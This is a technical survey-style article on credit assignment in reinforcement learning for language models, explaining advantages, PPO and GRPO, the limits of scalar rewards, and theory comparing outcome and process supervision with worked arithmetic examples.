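# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning from scalar and dense feedback

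## Rewards, advantages and the question of what earned them

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. An update then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more probable. Credit assignment is the problem of determining which actions led to the reward. The reward often arrives late and covers a long series of actions, many of which had no effect on it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines the task as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

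Credit assignment is especially hard for generative models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an image generator starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. The finished sample (one complete answer or image or, for an agent, one complete attempt at a task) results from hundreds or thousands of small choices. In training, the whole sample usually gets a single score, called a scalar reward.

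Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" like this:

1. 24 = 20 + 4
2. 17 × 20 = 340
3. 17 × 4 = 78
4. 340 + 78 = 418

The right answer is 408, so a checker that looks only at the last number gives the sample a reward of 0. Anyone who reads the working can see that the 78 is what should become less likely. The first two lines are true, and the fourth adds its two numbers correctly. Making "17 × 20 = 340" less likely would push the model away from a true statement. But the reward contains none of this information, since it would also be 0 if the mistake had come in line 1 or if all four lines had been nonsense.

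### Value and advantage

The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, with parameters $\theta$. The situation, or state $s_t$, is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. A trajectory is the whole run of states and actions, in this case one complete answer. The return $R$ is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end. Since the only reward comes after the last token, the return from any point in the answer is the final reward of 0 or 1.

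Three quantities follow:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The value $V$ is the average return if the policy continues from a given state. The action value $Q$ is the average return if the policy continues after picking a particular next token in that state. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better or worse that token is than the policy's average choice in that state.

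Suppose the model has written "17 × 4 =" and 80% of the time continues with 68, otherwise with 78. It reaches the right final answer 95% of the time after 68, but only 5% of the time after 78, when it corrects its mistake. The value before the choice is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so the advantage of 78 is 0.05 − 0.77 = −0.72 and that of 68 is 0.95 − 0.77 = +0.18. The advantage of 68 is fairly small because the model usually writes it anyway. If the model writes 78, the value has already fallen to 0.05 by the time it reaches its final sum, so ending on the wrong answer, 418, has an advantage of only −0.05.

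If the model solves this problem three times out of four from a fresh start, the advantages along the answer come to +0.02 for everything before the slip, −0.72 for the 78 and −0.05 for the rest. They add up to −0.75, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.75. For text with a single reward at the end, true advantages always divide the difference between the final reward and the starting value among the tokens. This is because the next state is the old state with one more token attached, so $Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ and the sum of the advantages telescopes.

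Advantage is the most common measure of credit, but others are defensible. Pignatelli and colleagues find broad agreement on the informal idea of credit and much less on the mathematics. An action's credit depends heavily on what it is compared with. Writing 78 scores −0.72 against the model's average behaviour, but 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 against the alternative of writing 68. For this reason, Zhang (2026) argues in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that any claim about credit should specify the replacement action and how the sample continues afterwards.

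### The policy gradient

To turn these quantities into learning, one needs a rule for changing the parameters. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard one, the policy gradient, in this form:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes token $a_t$ more probable in its context. The size of the advantage sets how far to move them, and its sign sets whether to move along this direction or against it. The sum runs over units, which are tokens here but could be reasoning steps or an agent's turns, and each unit's credit is the weight on its term.

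Several other weights can replace the advantage without changing the gradient on average. Schulman and colleagues list the total reward of the trajectory, the reward that follows the action, and that reward minus a baseline, among others. So training can weight every token of the multiplication by the same final reward. Over enough samples, the updates to the 340 and the 78 would still differ as they should, but the gradient estimates would be noisier. The advantage gives almost the lowest variance of these weights, but its exact value is unknown in practice, so training code has to estimate it.

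A baseline is a number that one subtracts from the return before using it as a weight. Without one, rewards of 0 and 1 behave oddly. A wrong answer has weight 0 and teaches nothing, while a right answer makes all its tokens more likely, including any slip that happened to do no harm. With a baseline of 0.75 the wrong answer gets −0.75 and the right one +0.25. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1:

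$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Multiplying this sum by any constant still gives zero. The argument holds as long as the baseline depends only on what came before the action. The value $V(s_t)$ meets that condition, and the return minus $V(s_t)$ is a noisy estimate of the advantage.

### PPO and GRPO

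Two algorithms recur throughout the work on language models. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, reuses samples from a slightly older copy of the policy. It replaces the log-probability with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the new policy's probability for the token to the old policy's, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, the clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. This is weaker than it sounds: the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive and puts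 no hard limit on the ratio itself. Clipping also has no bearing on which token deserves credit. It governs only how far one round of updates should go.

The credit in PPO comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict $V$ at every token. From its predictions one can form the one-step difference $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that step. Schulman and colleagues combine these differences into what they call generalized advantage estimation, which, with no discount on later rewards, reads

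$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the sum equals the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which gives a noisy gradient that is correct on average however poor the critic is. At 0, only the single difference remains, so the estimate is much less noisy but includes the critic's errors. With a good critic and $\lambda$ near 0, the 78 in the example would receive about −0.72 and the 340 almost zero.

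A critic for a language model is expensive, since it is typically about as large as the model it serves. It is also hard to train: usually only the last token receives a reward, yet the critic has to be accurate at every token. On these grounds *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization. GRPO draws a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores each one, and sets

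$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

for every token $t$ of answer $i$. The group mean does the critic's work as a baseline. Take eight answers to 17 × 24, six right and two wrong. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token in a right answer gets +0.58 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.73. The true "17 × 20 = 340" gets −1.73 as well. Giving every unit the same credit in this way is broadcasting.

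The group mean includes the answer's own reward. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule about baselines, but its only effect on the numerator is to shrink it by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which is negligible with the 64 answers per question used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the deviation there is small. If seven of the eight answers had been right, the tokens of the one wrong answer would have received an advantage of −2.65.

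### Rich feedback and fine-grained credit

The amount of information in the feedback is separate from how finely the algorithm distributes the update, and improving one does not automatically improve the other.

GRPO with a right-or-wrong checker has coarse feedback and coarse credit, since each response gets one reward and all its tokens get the same advantage. PPO with a critic starts from the same reward but gives the tokens different credit, because the critic has learned from many earlier samples what usually happens after a similar partial answer. Fine-grained credit therefore doesn't require rich feedback, but it does require some other source of knowledge about the parts of a response, and it is only as good as that source.

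Suppose a grader marks each line of the multiplication (correct, correct, wrong, correct), and the training code averages the marks and assigns 0.75 to every token. These marks are dense feedback, meaning information about parts of the sample, and they show where the error is. Averaging discards that information, so the 78 gets the same weight as the 340. The only remaining benefit of marking each line is a better overall score.

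*DeepSeekMath* also describes a second version of GRPO that combines rich feedback with finer credit. A separate model gives each intermediate step a score, called a process reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. In the worked example, the last line is no longer penalized for the 78, because its sum leaves out line 3. Lines 1 and 2 are still penalized, because their sums include line 3's low score. So even when the error is located exactly and the update varies from line to line, the credit can differ from the true advantage, which was close to zero for lines 1 and 2.

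### Time, parts and parameters

Credit can also be divided either over time, among the actions in a sequence, or among the parts of a single action, as when a robot sets six joints at once. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* treats these as distinct subproblems. In plain text they coincide, because the parts of an answer are produced one after another. In an agent's work, one is nested inside the other, and Zhang describes finding the critical turn and then the tokens that mattered within it. In images the two are separate. The denoising steps can serve as the sequence of actions, but each step changes the whole picture, so assigning blame for a malformed hand in one corner means identifying both the step and the region that went wrong.

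Credit must also be assigned to the network's millions or billions of parameters, each of which contributes to every token. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, which gives the exact derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ with respect to every parameter. Once each token has its credit, the rest of the update is calculus. If that credit is wrong, backpropagation propagates the error to every weight just as precisely.

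(The literature's vocabulary is a trap here. "Structural credit assignment" means credit to components of an action in Tavakoli's thesis and credit to network parameters in the survey by Pignatelli and colleagues, while Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, uses it for credit to the individual agents in a team.)

### Origins, and why the problem came back

Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. He observed that a game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but that a vast number of internal decisions contribute to the result. He asked whether a machine that had made a million decisions could give each one a millionth of the credit, and answered that this works only if the decisions are nearly independent, in which case the machine cannot solve much. One program of the period was designed to learn to write short computer programs by reinforcing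 individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. By Minsky's account, it took about a thousand times longer than chance would have, and he attributed the failure to credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six definitions of the problem from recent papers and find that all six paraphrase Minsky's question.

The first lasting solution was to learn a prediction and use it in place of the missing feedback. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), explored a system that balances a pole on a cart and receives no feedback until the pole falls or the cart hits the end of its track. One component chose how to push the cart, and another, the ancestor of today's critics, learned to convert the rare failure signal into a moment-by-moment evaluation. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) generalized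 the idea. Temporal-difference methods learn from the difference between one prediction and the next (the $\delta_t$ above), whereas conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. In the multiplication example, this difference between predictions would appear as a fall from 0.77 to 0.05 when the 78 appears, one line before the final answer.

Credit assignment wasn't a problem for language models at first, because developers trained them to predict the next word of existing text, which gives every token its own correct target. It became a mild problem around 2022, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Answers ran to about 500 tokens, by Zhang's estimate, and PPO's critic handled credit assignment, though how well it did so is debated. Training on verifiable problems made the problem conspicuous. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning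 model trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards, averages around 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition, with one verdict for all of them. At the same time, GRPO was making it normal to train without a critic.

Agentic tasks make each sample even longer. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Zhang's survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026 includes 56 methods designed mainly to assign credit in language model training.

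## What one reward per sample can and cannot teach

Broadcasting penalizes the true line "17 × 20 = 340" in wrong answers but rewards it in right ones. With the weights from the group of eight, these updates cancel on average, while the 78 gets an average weight of about −1.6. But in any single answer, a token's weight mostly reflects what happened elsewhere. Feng warns in *Training LLMs using RL* that the variance of the resulting gradient estimate can be enormous, and a simple arithmetic example shows how large it can get.

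### One decisive choice among a thousand

Take a sample that consists of 1,000 independent binary choices. Each choice $a_i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$, which sets the probability of a 1 through the logistic function, and every probability starts at 0.5. The reward $R$ is 1 if choice number 371 comes out as 1, and 0 otherwise. The other 999 choices have no effect. With a baseline of 0.5, broadcasting gives parameter $i$ the gradient

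$$g_i = (R - 0.5)(a_i - 0.5)$$

where the second bracket is the derivative of the choice's log-probability. For choice 371 the reward equals the choice, so the two brackets always have the same sign and the gradient is always 0.25. For any other choice the brackets are independent. Their product is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

A single sample therefore moves each useless parameter exactly as far as the useful one. Together the 999 errors form a vector of length 0.25 × √999 ≈ 7.9, about 32 times as long as the signal. Averaging over N samples divides the length of the noise by √N, so the noise is as long as the signal after about 1,000 samples. If each choice were weighted by its true advantage (±0.5 for choice 371, zero for the rest), one sample would give the exact gradient.

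The learner needs the thousand samples because it averages gradients. A method that assumes exactly one choice is decisive could find it much sooner from the same data by looking for the choice that matches the reward every time. An irrelevant choice matches $N$ rewards in a row with probability $2^{-N}$, so after 20 samples the chance that any of the 999 irrelevant choices still matches every reward is about one in a thousand. Broadcasting can therefore waste information that the scalar rewards contain.

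In this example the noise also does little harm. Over 1,000 small updates, the decisive parameter moves 250 times the learning rate in the right direction, while a typical useless parameter, which has no effect on the reward, drifts about 8 times the learning rate in either direction.

### Shared parameters and dependent choices

A language model produces all its tokens with the same weights, so an update to one token also changes the others. At the extreme, all 1,000 choices would share a single $\theta$. Its gradient would be the sum of the 1,000 terms, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 7.9, so one sample would push $\theta$ the right way only slightly more often than the wrong way. A real network lies between fully separate and fully shared parameters. Sharing also helps, because what the model learns about 17 × 4 in one answer carries over to other problems, and weak signals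 from many prompts can add up in the same weights.

Tokens also depend on each other, which could make the noise worse. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to remarks in an interview, Jang (2026) splits the variance of the broadcast gradient for $T$ tokens into $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances between pairs of tokens. Jang concludes that the variance grows with $T^2$ in the worst case.

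For a reward between 0 and 1, that worst case can't occur if the samples come from the current policy. Write $S_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, and $b$ for a baseline between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)^2\,\big\|\sum_t S_t\big\|^2\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\sum_t S_t\big\|^2\Big] \;=\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\|S_t\|^2\big]$$

The inequality holds because $(R-b)^2$ is at most 1. The equality holds because $S_t$ has mean zero given everything before it, so the products of different tokens' gradients average to zero. This is also why adding a baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate. If the tokens contribute equally, the bound grows in proportion to length, no matter how strongly the tokens depend on each other.

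Tokens don't contribute equally. In the binary example, a choice that comes out as 1 with probability 0.99 has a gradient variance only 4% as large as a fair coin's. The model learns very little from a token it would have written anyway, and such a token adds very little noise.

Zhang's survey contains two conflicting claims about how the number of turns affects the signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang first puts the ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse for an agent with 100 turns and a binary reward than for a single-turn answer, but later writes that no universal multiplier follows from the horizon alone, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the actions' gradients vary together. The later claim is right. With 100 fair and independent choices, one of them decisive, about 100 samples are needed for signal to match noise. The hundredfold figure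 describes that case as a ratio of variances, though in length the noise is ten times the signal. But if each of the 99 irrelevant choices has one option with a probability of 0.99, four samples are enough. The hundredfold comparison also treats a single-turn answer as one action, when it may contain thousands of tokens that all get the same weight.

Long episodes cause trouble in practice. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents given a single reward per episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Zhang treats this as evidence of one way training can fail and does not draw a scaling law from it.

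### How much a verdict can tell

Noise is one limit on learning from a single reward. Another is the amount of information in the reward itself. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, the result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At $p = 0.5$ the verdict is worth 1 bit. At $p = 0.01$ it is worth 0.08, since the learner could have predicted the failure.

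GRPO adds a threshold to this gradual decline. It subtracts the group's mean reward, so if all the answers in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. For groups of eight, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$:

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of 8 with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
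| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

The table is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups help only partly. Even with 64 answers per question, a success rate of 1% leaves 53% of groups with no correct answer and therefore no training signal. Training code can discard these groups, but only after generating them. When one answer in a group of eight succeeds, each of its tokens gets an advantage of +2.65, and each token in the seven failures gets −0.38. The update from that group then depends heavily on a single answer, including anything accidental in it.

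A graded reward can carry more than one bit. If a program passes four of its eight tests, a score of 0.5 gives more information than a plain fail, but it doesn't show which part of the program to change.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares these amounts with what a model can learn from ordinary text. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token can provide at most about 16 bits because there are some 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens. Most tokens are partly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

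Ord notes that versions of DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on competition problems, so in reinforcement learning a single verdict at the end supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software and research tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that each attempt uses a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

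The direction of this estimate is hard to dispute, but its size is a weaker guide to learning than it seems. Ord points out that both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than either. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment may contain dozens of bits that nobody needs, whereas a verdict on a proof bears directly on the task. Ord suspects that having less information to learn from will make models' abilities narrower. He thinks reinforcement learning can produce great skill in the areas that a developer trains on, with less of the spillover into other areas that pre-training gave. He offers this as a hypothesis, which can't be tested with the bit counts alone.

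### Small updates that work

If the rewards contain so little information, a small change to the network should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. At rank 1, an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million numbers to train.

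The experimenters trained Llama-3.1-8B on math problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. They rewarded correct answers and subtracted the group's mean reward, as GRPO does. They tried a range of learning rates for each adapter size and for full fine-tuning, since an unsuitable learning rate could make either look worse than it is. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on a harder problem set gave nearly identical training curves for all adapter sizes and full fine-tuning, and similar results on competition problems held out from training.

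Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a simple count. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so at one bit per answer the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. In the lab's supervised experiments, by contrast, where every token is a target, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

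The result is consistent with the information argument but doesn't prove it. A rank-1 adapter might also be enough because the base model can already solve many of these problems and only needs to use its better habits more often, which could take a small change regardless of what the reward contained. The experiment shows how much capacity the network needs to learn from a scalar reward. Because every run gave all the tokens of an answer the same weight, it can't show whether finer credit would have extracted more from the same samples.

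In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters. Their adapter multiplies fixed random matrices by a tiny trained vector and shares the vector across the network's layers. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training on worked solutions with the same adapter reached 83%. The size of GRPO's gain is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 76% in its text and 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from another study. The gain is more convincing on harder tests, where training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2.

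Morris and colleagues put the useful information in a group of $k$ answers at $k \cdot H(R)$ bits per prompt, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. They attribute the success of such small updates to the kind of information they contain. Supervised training on a worked solution has to store both the method and much incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, features that affect the reward correlate with it, while other features cancel out as the model draws new samples.

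That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is confounded. The supervised runs learned from solutions the model hadn't written, and the paper acknowledges that this may change how training behaves. It also mentions evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems in pre-training. Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, which is surely too little to hold a method for solving word problems. The GSM8K run, with three passes over 7,500 problems and four answers to each, produced 90,000 rewards. At least for this model, a scalar reward seems to have selected and strengthened an ability that was already there, and this needed only a small fraction of the information the rewards could carry.

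### Opposite faults with equal scores

The number of bits in a reward doesn't indicate which distinctions the reward makes. Suppose someone asks an image generator for three red apples on a blue plate. The first image shows three red apples on a green plate, and the second shows four red apples on a blue plate. A scorer that gives half a point for the correct count and half for the correct plate color rates both images at 0.5, even though their errors differ.

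If a GRPO group contained only these two kinds of image, the advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing, although between them the images contain everything the prompt asked for. If the group also contained complete failures, both kinds would get the same positive advantage, and the update would make both the right count and the green plate in the first image more likely. Separate scores for count and colour would distinguish the two kinds. Within a pair of such images, the first gets +1 for count and −1 for colour, and the second gets the reverse. Each image's scores still add up to zero, so separate scores help only if the training code can apply the count score to the apples and the colour score to the plate. Researchers have found this kind of conflict in practice, measuring disagreement between overall preference scores for images and itemised checks.

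Text has the same problem, and a right answer can come from faulty steps just as a wrong one can. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 78 and then adds 340 and 78 to get 408, the two errors cancel and GRPO makes both more likely.

Repeated sampling can undo some of this. If count and plate colour vary independently across images, those with a blue plate will average half a point more than those with a green one, and enough samples will reveal the difference. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states the condition precisely for outcome supervision, where the learner sees every step but is told only the final result. Any test of whether a step was correct therefore has to rely on how that step changes the distribution of outcomes.

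Some faults don't affect whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model always writes that 24 is a prime number before multiplying correctly and getting the right answer. Grading only the final answer will not discourage the false statement, however many samples are graded, because the statement doesn't change the reward. Assigning credit to individual steps wouldn't help either if that credit is derived from the same grades. Correcting a fault like this requires a different source of feedback.

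### Why a single number often suffices

Even so, the most visible successes of reinforcement learning on language models came from outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1, rewarded for whether its answers were right, learned to solve competition problems with long chains of reasoning. Zhang argues that the noise stays manageable because a single answer contains few critical decisions relative to its length. Scale also helped, since noise can be averaged out over many answers. Thinking Machines Lab counts 10,400 training steps for a sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

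This shows that a model can learn multi-step reasoning without step-by-step feedback. To tell whether broadcasting used those 5.3 million answers well, we would need to compare it with a second run that used finer credit but had the same starting model and budget.

A scalar reward can also measure what the developer actually wants, such as whether the tests passed or the answer was helpful, because it scores the whole sample. Jang argues that developers keep scoring whole answers because rewards for individual tokens are often misspecified. If each token's reward were correct, the policy gradient for each action could ignore earlier rewards, which would reduce variance. Incorrect token rewards would instead train the model towards the wrong target, and collecting more samples would reduce the noise without correcting that target. A developer with a reliable checker for final answers but only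 a doubtful one for steps may therefore do better by scoring final answers.

Evolution strategies do without credit inside the sample altogether. Qiu and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune language models. In the standard form of the method, the algorithm makes several copies of the model, adds a small random perturbation to the parameters of each, scores the copies' answers, and moves the original towards the perturbations that scored well:

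$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random direction for copy $i$, $r_i$ its reward, $\sigma$ the size of the perturbations and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The algorithm doesn't assign weights to tokens or need backpropagation. Because each copy keeps one perturbation for the whole answer, a longer answer adds no random draws to the estimate.

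The difficulty moves to the parameters. With billions of them, nearly all of any random perturbation should be irrelevant to the task, just as 999 of the 1,000 choices were. The method still works, which suggests that useful changes are easy to find, perhaps because many directions lead to similar improvements. That would fit the results with tiny adapters. The method's success shows that at least some fine-tuning can work without assigning credit to tokens, but not whether this makes training more efficient.

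### The theorem on outcome and process supervision

The strongest theoretical defence of outcome rewards is *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). They compare learning from trajectories with a reward for each step (process supervision) and learning from trajectories with only the sum of those rewards (outcome supervision). They prove that learning from the sums is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps $H$.

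Their method first recovers the missing step rewards. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards, added up along each trajectory, come closest to the observed totals in a least-squares sense. It then fills in the estimated rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that expects a reward at each step. With $n$ trajectories, the error in the estimated performance of a policy $\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

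$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}$ is the same quantity under the estimated rewards. The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state more often than the policy that collected the data.

Coverage of individual states and actions is enough. This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel along every trajectory in the data, with one step too high and the next too low, and then stop cancelling when a new policy combines the steps differently. Preventing this would seem to require coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder to achieve.

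The proof rules this out by using states that appear often in the data. Suppose two beginnings, P and P′, lead to the same state, and two endings, S and S′, continue from it. If the errors cancel in both P–S and P′–S, then P and P′ must have the same error. If they also cancel in P–S′, then S and S′ must have the same error. The errors must therefore cancel in the remaining combination, P′–S′, as well.

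The theorem supports learning from outcome data, but broadcasting is only one way to use such data. Jia and colleagues likewise suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. The thousand-choice example has 1,000 candidate reward functions, one for each choice that might be decisive, and the theorem's bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. Finding the right candidate took about 20 samples, whereas broadcasting took about 1,000 for the averaged gradient to emerge from the noise.

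The equivalence also requires that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, and that the existing data cover what the new policy will do. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed the last requirement in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* by letting the learner collect its own data. Outcome rewards again need only about $H$ times as many samples as step rewards, provided that some fixed distribution of data could cover all the policies under consideration. They also give a simpler algorithm for processes where an action fully determines the next state, as in text. It fits a value function whose step-to-step differences must add up to the observed outcome.

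But they also construct problems where the equivalence fails. These have only two steps, the learner knows in advance how actions lead to states, and the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward at each step, existing algorithms need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially in $d$. The gap arises because adding the two rewards hides structure that the learner needs for its search, not because the episodes are long. No distribution of data covers the possible policies well enough to make up for this.

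Even where the equivalence holds, a polynomial difference can be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for process supervision that grows as $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps, and notes that this is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues. It reports that process supervision needs 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. It describes the first figure as a measurement, but both equal $n/\ln n$ to the decimal place given, so they add little evidence beyond the formula. In the bound of Jia and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as $H^3$. That factor is 8,000 for a solution of 20 steps and about 10¹³ for an answer of 23,000 tokens. This upper bound may greatly overstate the real requirement, but it is too large to show that learning from one reward per answer is practical when each token counts as a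 step.

The proof has a more basic problem with tokens. It relies on different beginnings leading to the same state, but in a language model the state is the entire text so far. Two answers that differ in their first word never share a state again, even if both reach "17 × 4 =" a few lines later. In their discussion of preference training, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for tokens, covering states and actions essentially reduces to covering whole trajectories, the demanding condition that the theorem had avoided. One could treat equivalent partial answers as the same state, but someone would have to decide which are equivalent. The alternative is to make a state recur deliberately, by stopping an answer partway and having the model continue several times from that point.

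## Estimating the value of a partial answer

The value of a partial answer is the chance that the model, writing as it usually does, will get the reward from there. To estimate the value after the second line of an answer, we can have the model finish the answer a hundred times from that point and calculate the fraction of endings that are correct. Repeating this after the third line gives a second fraction, and the difference between the two is the third line's credit.

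Suppose a model starts a problem with a 0.5 chance of solving it. Step 1 sets up the right equation and raises the chance to 0.6. Step 2 drops a minus sign, and the chance falls to 0.2. Step 3 leaves it at 0.2, and step 4 gives a wrong answer, so the reward is 0. The credits for the four steps are +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2. Like the advantages in the multiplication example, they sum to the reward minus the starting value, here −0.5. Broadcasting with a baseline of 0.5 would give every step −0.5, including step 1, which helped.

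These credits depend on the model as well as on the text. The −0.4 reflects how rarely this model recovers from a lost minus sign, and a model that checked its work more often would have a smaller drop. A credit of 0 is also ambiguous. Step 3 could be a sound line that the model nearly always writes at that point, or a second mistake in an answer that was already likely to be wrong. The final credit is −0.2 because one continuation in five would still have reached the right answer after step 3, and this one didn't.

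### The learned critic

PPO gets its values from a critic, which reads a partial answer and predicts its value in a single pass. Training usually fits the prediction at each token to the return that followed, by minimizing the squared error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $G_t$ for the return from token $t$, which here is just the final reward. In the example, the critic's target after step 1 is therefore 0, although the true value there is 0.6. It can learn the 0.6 only from many similar beginnings with mixed outcomes.

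Generalized advantage estimation then turns the predictions into credit. Its full form includes a discount $\gamma$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\big(r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\big)$$

The large bracket holds the temporal-difference error at token $k$. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less, which penalizes length when the only reward comes at the end of the text. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer of 500 tokens is worth only 0.007 at its first token. Developers of language models commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 for this reason (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*).

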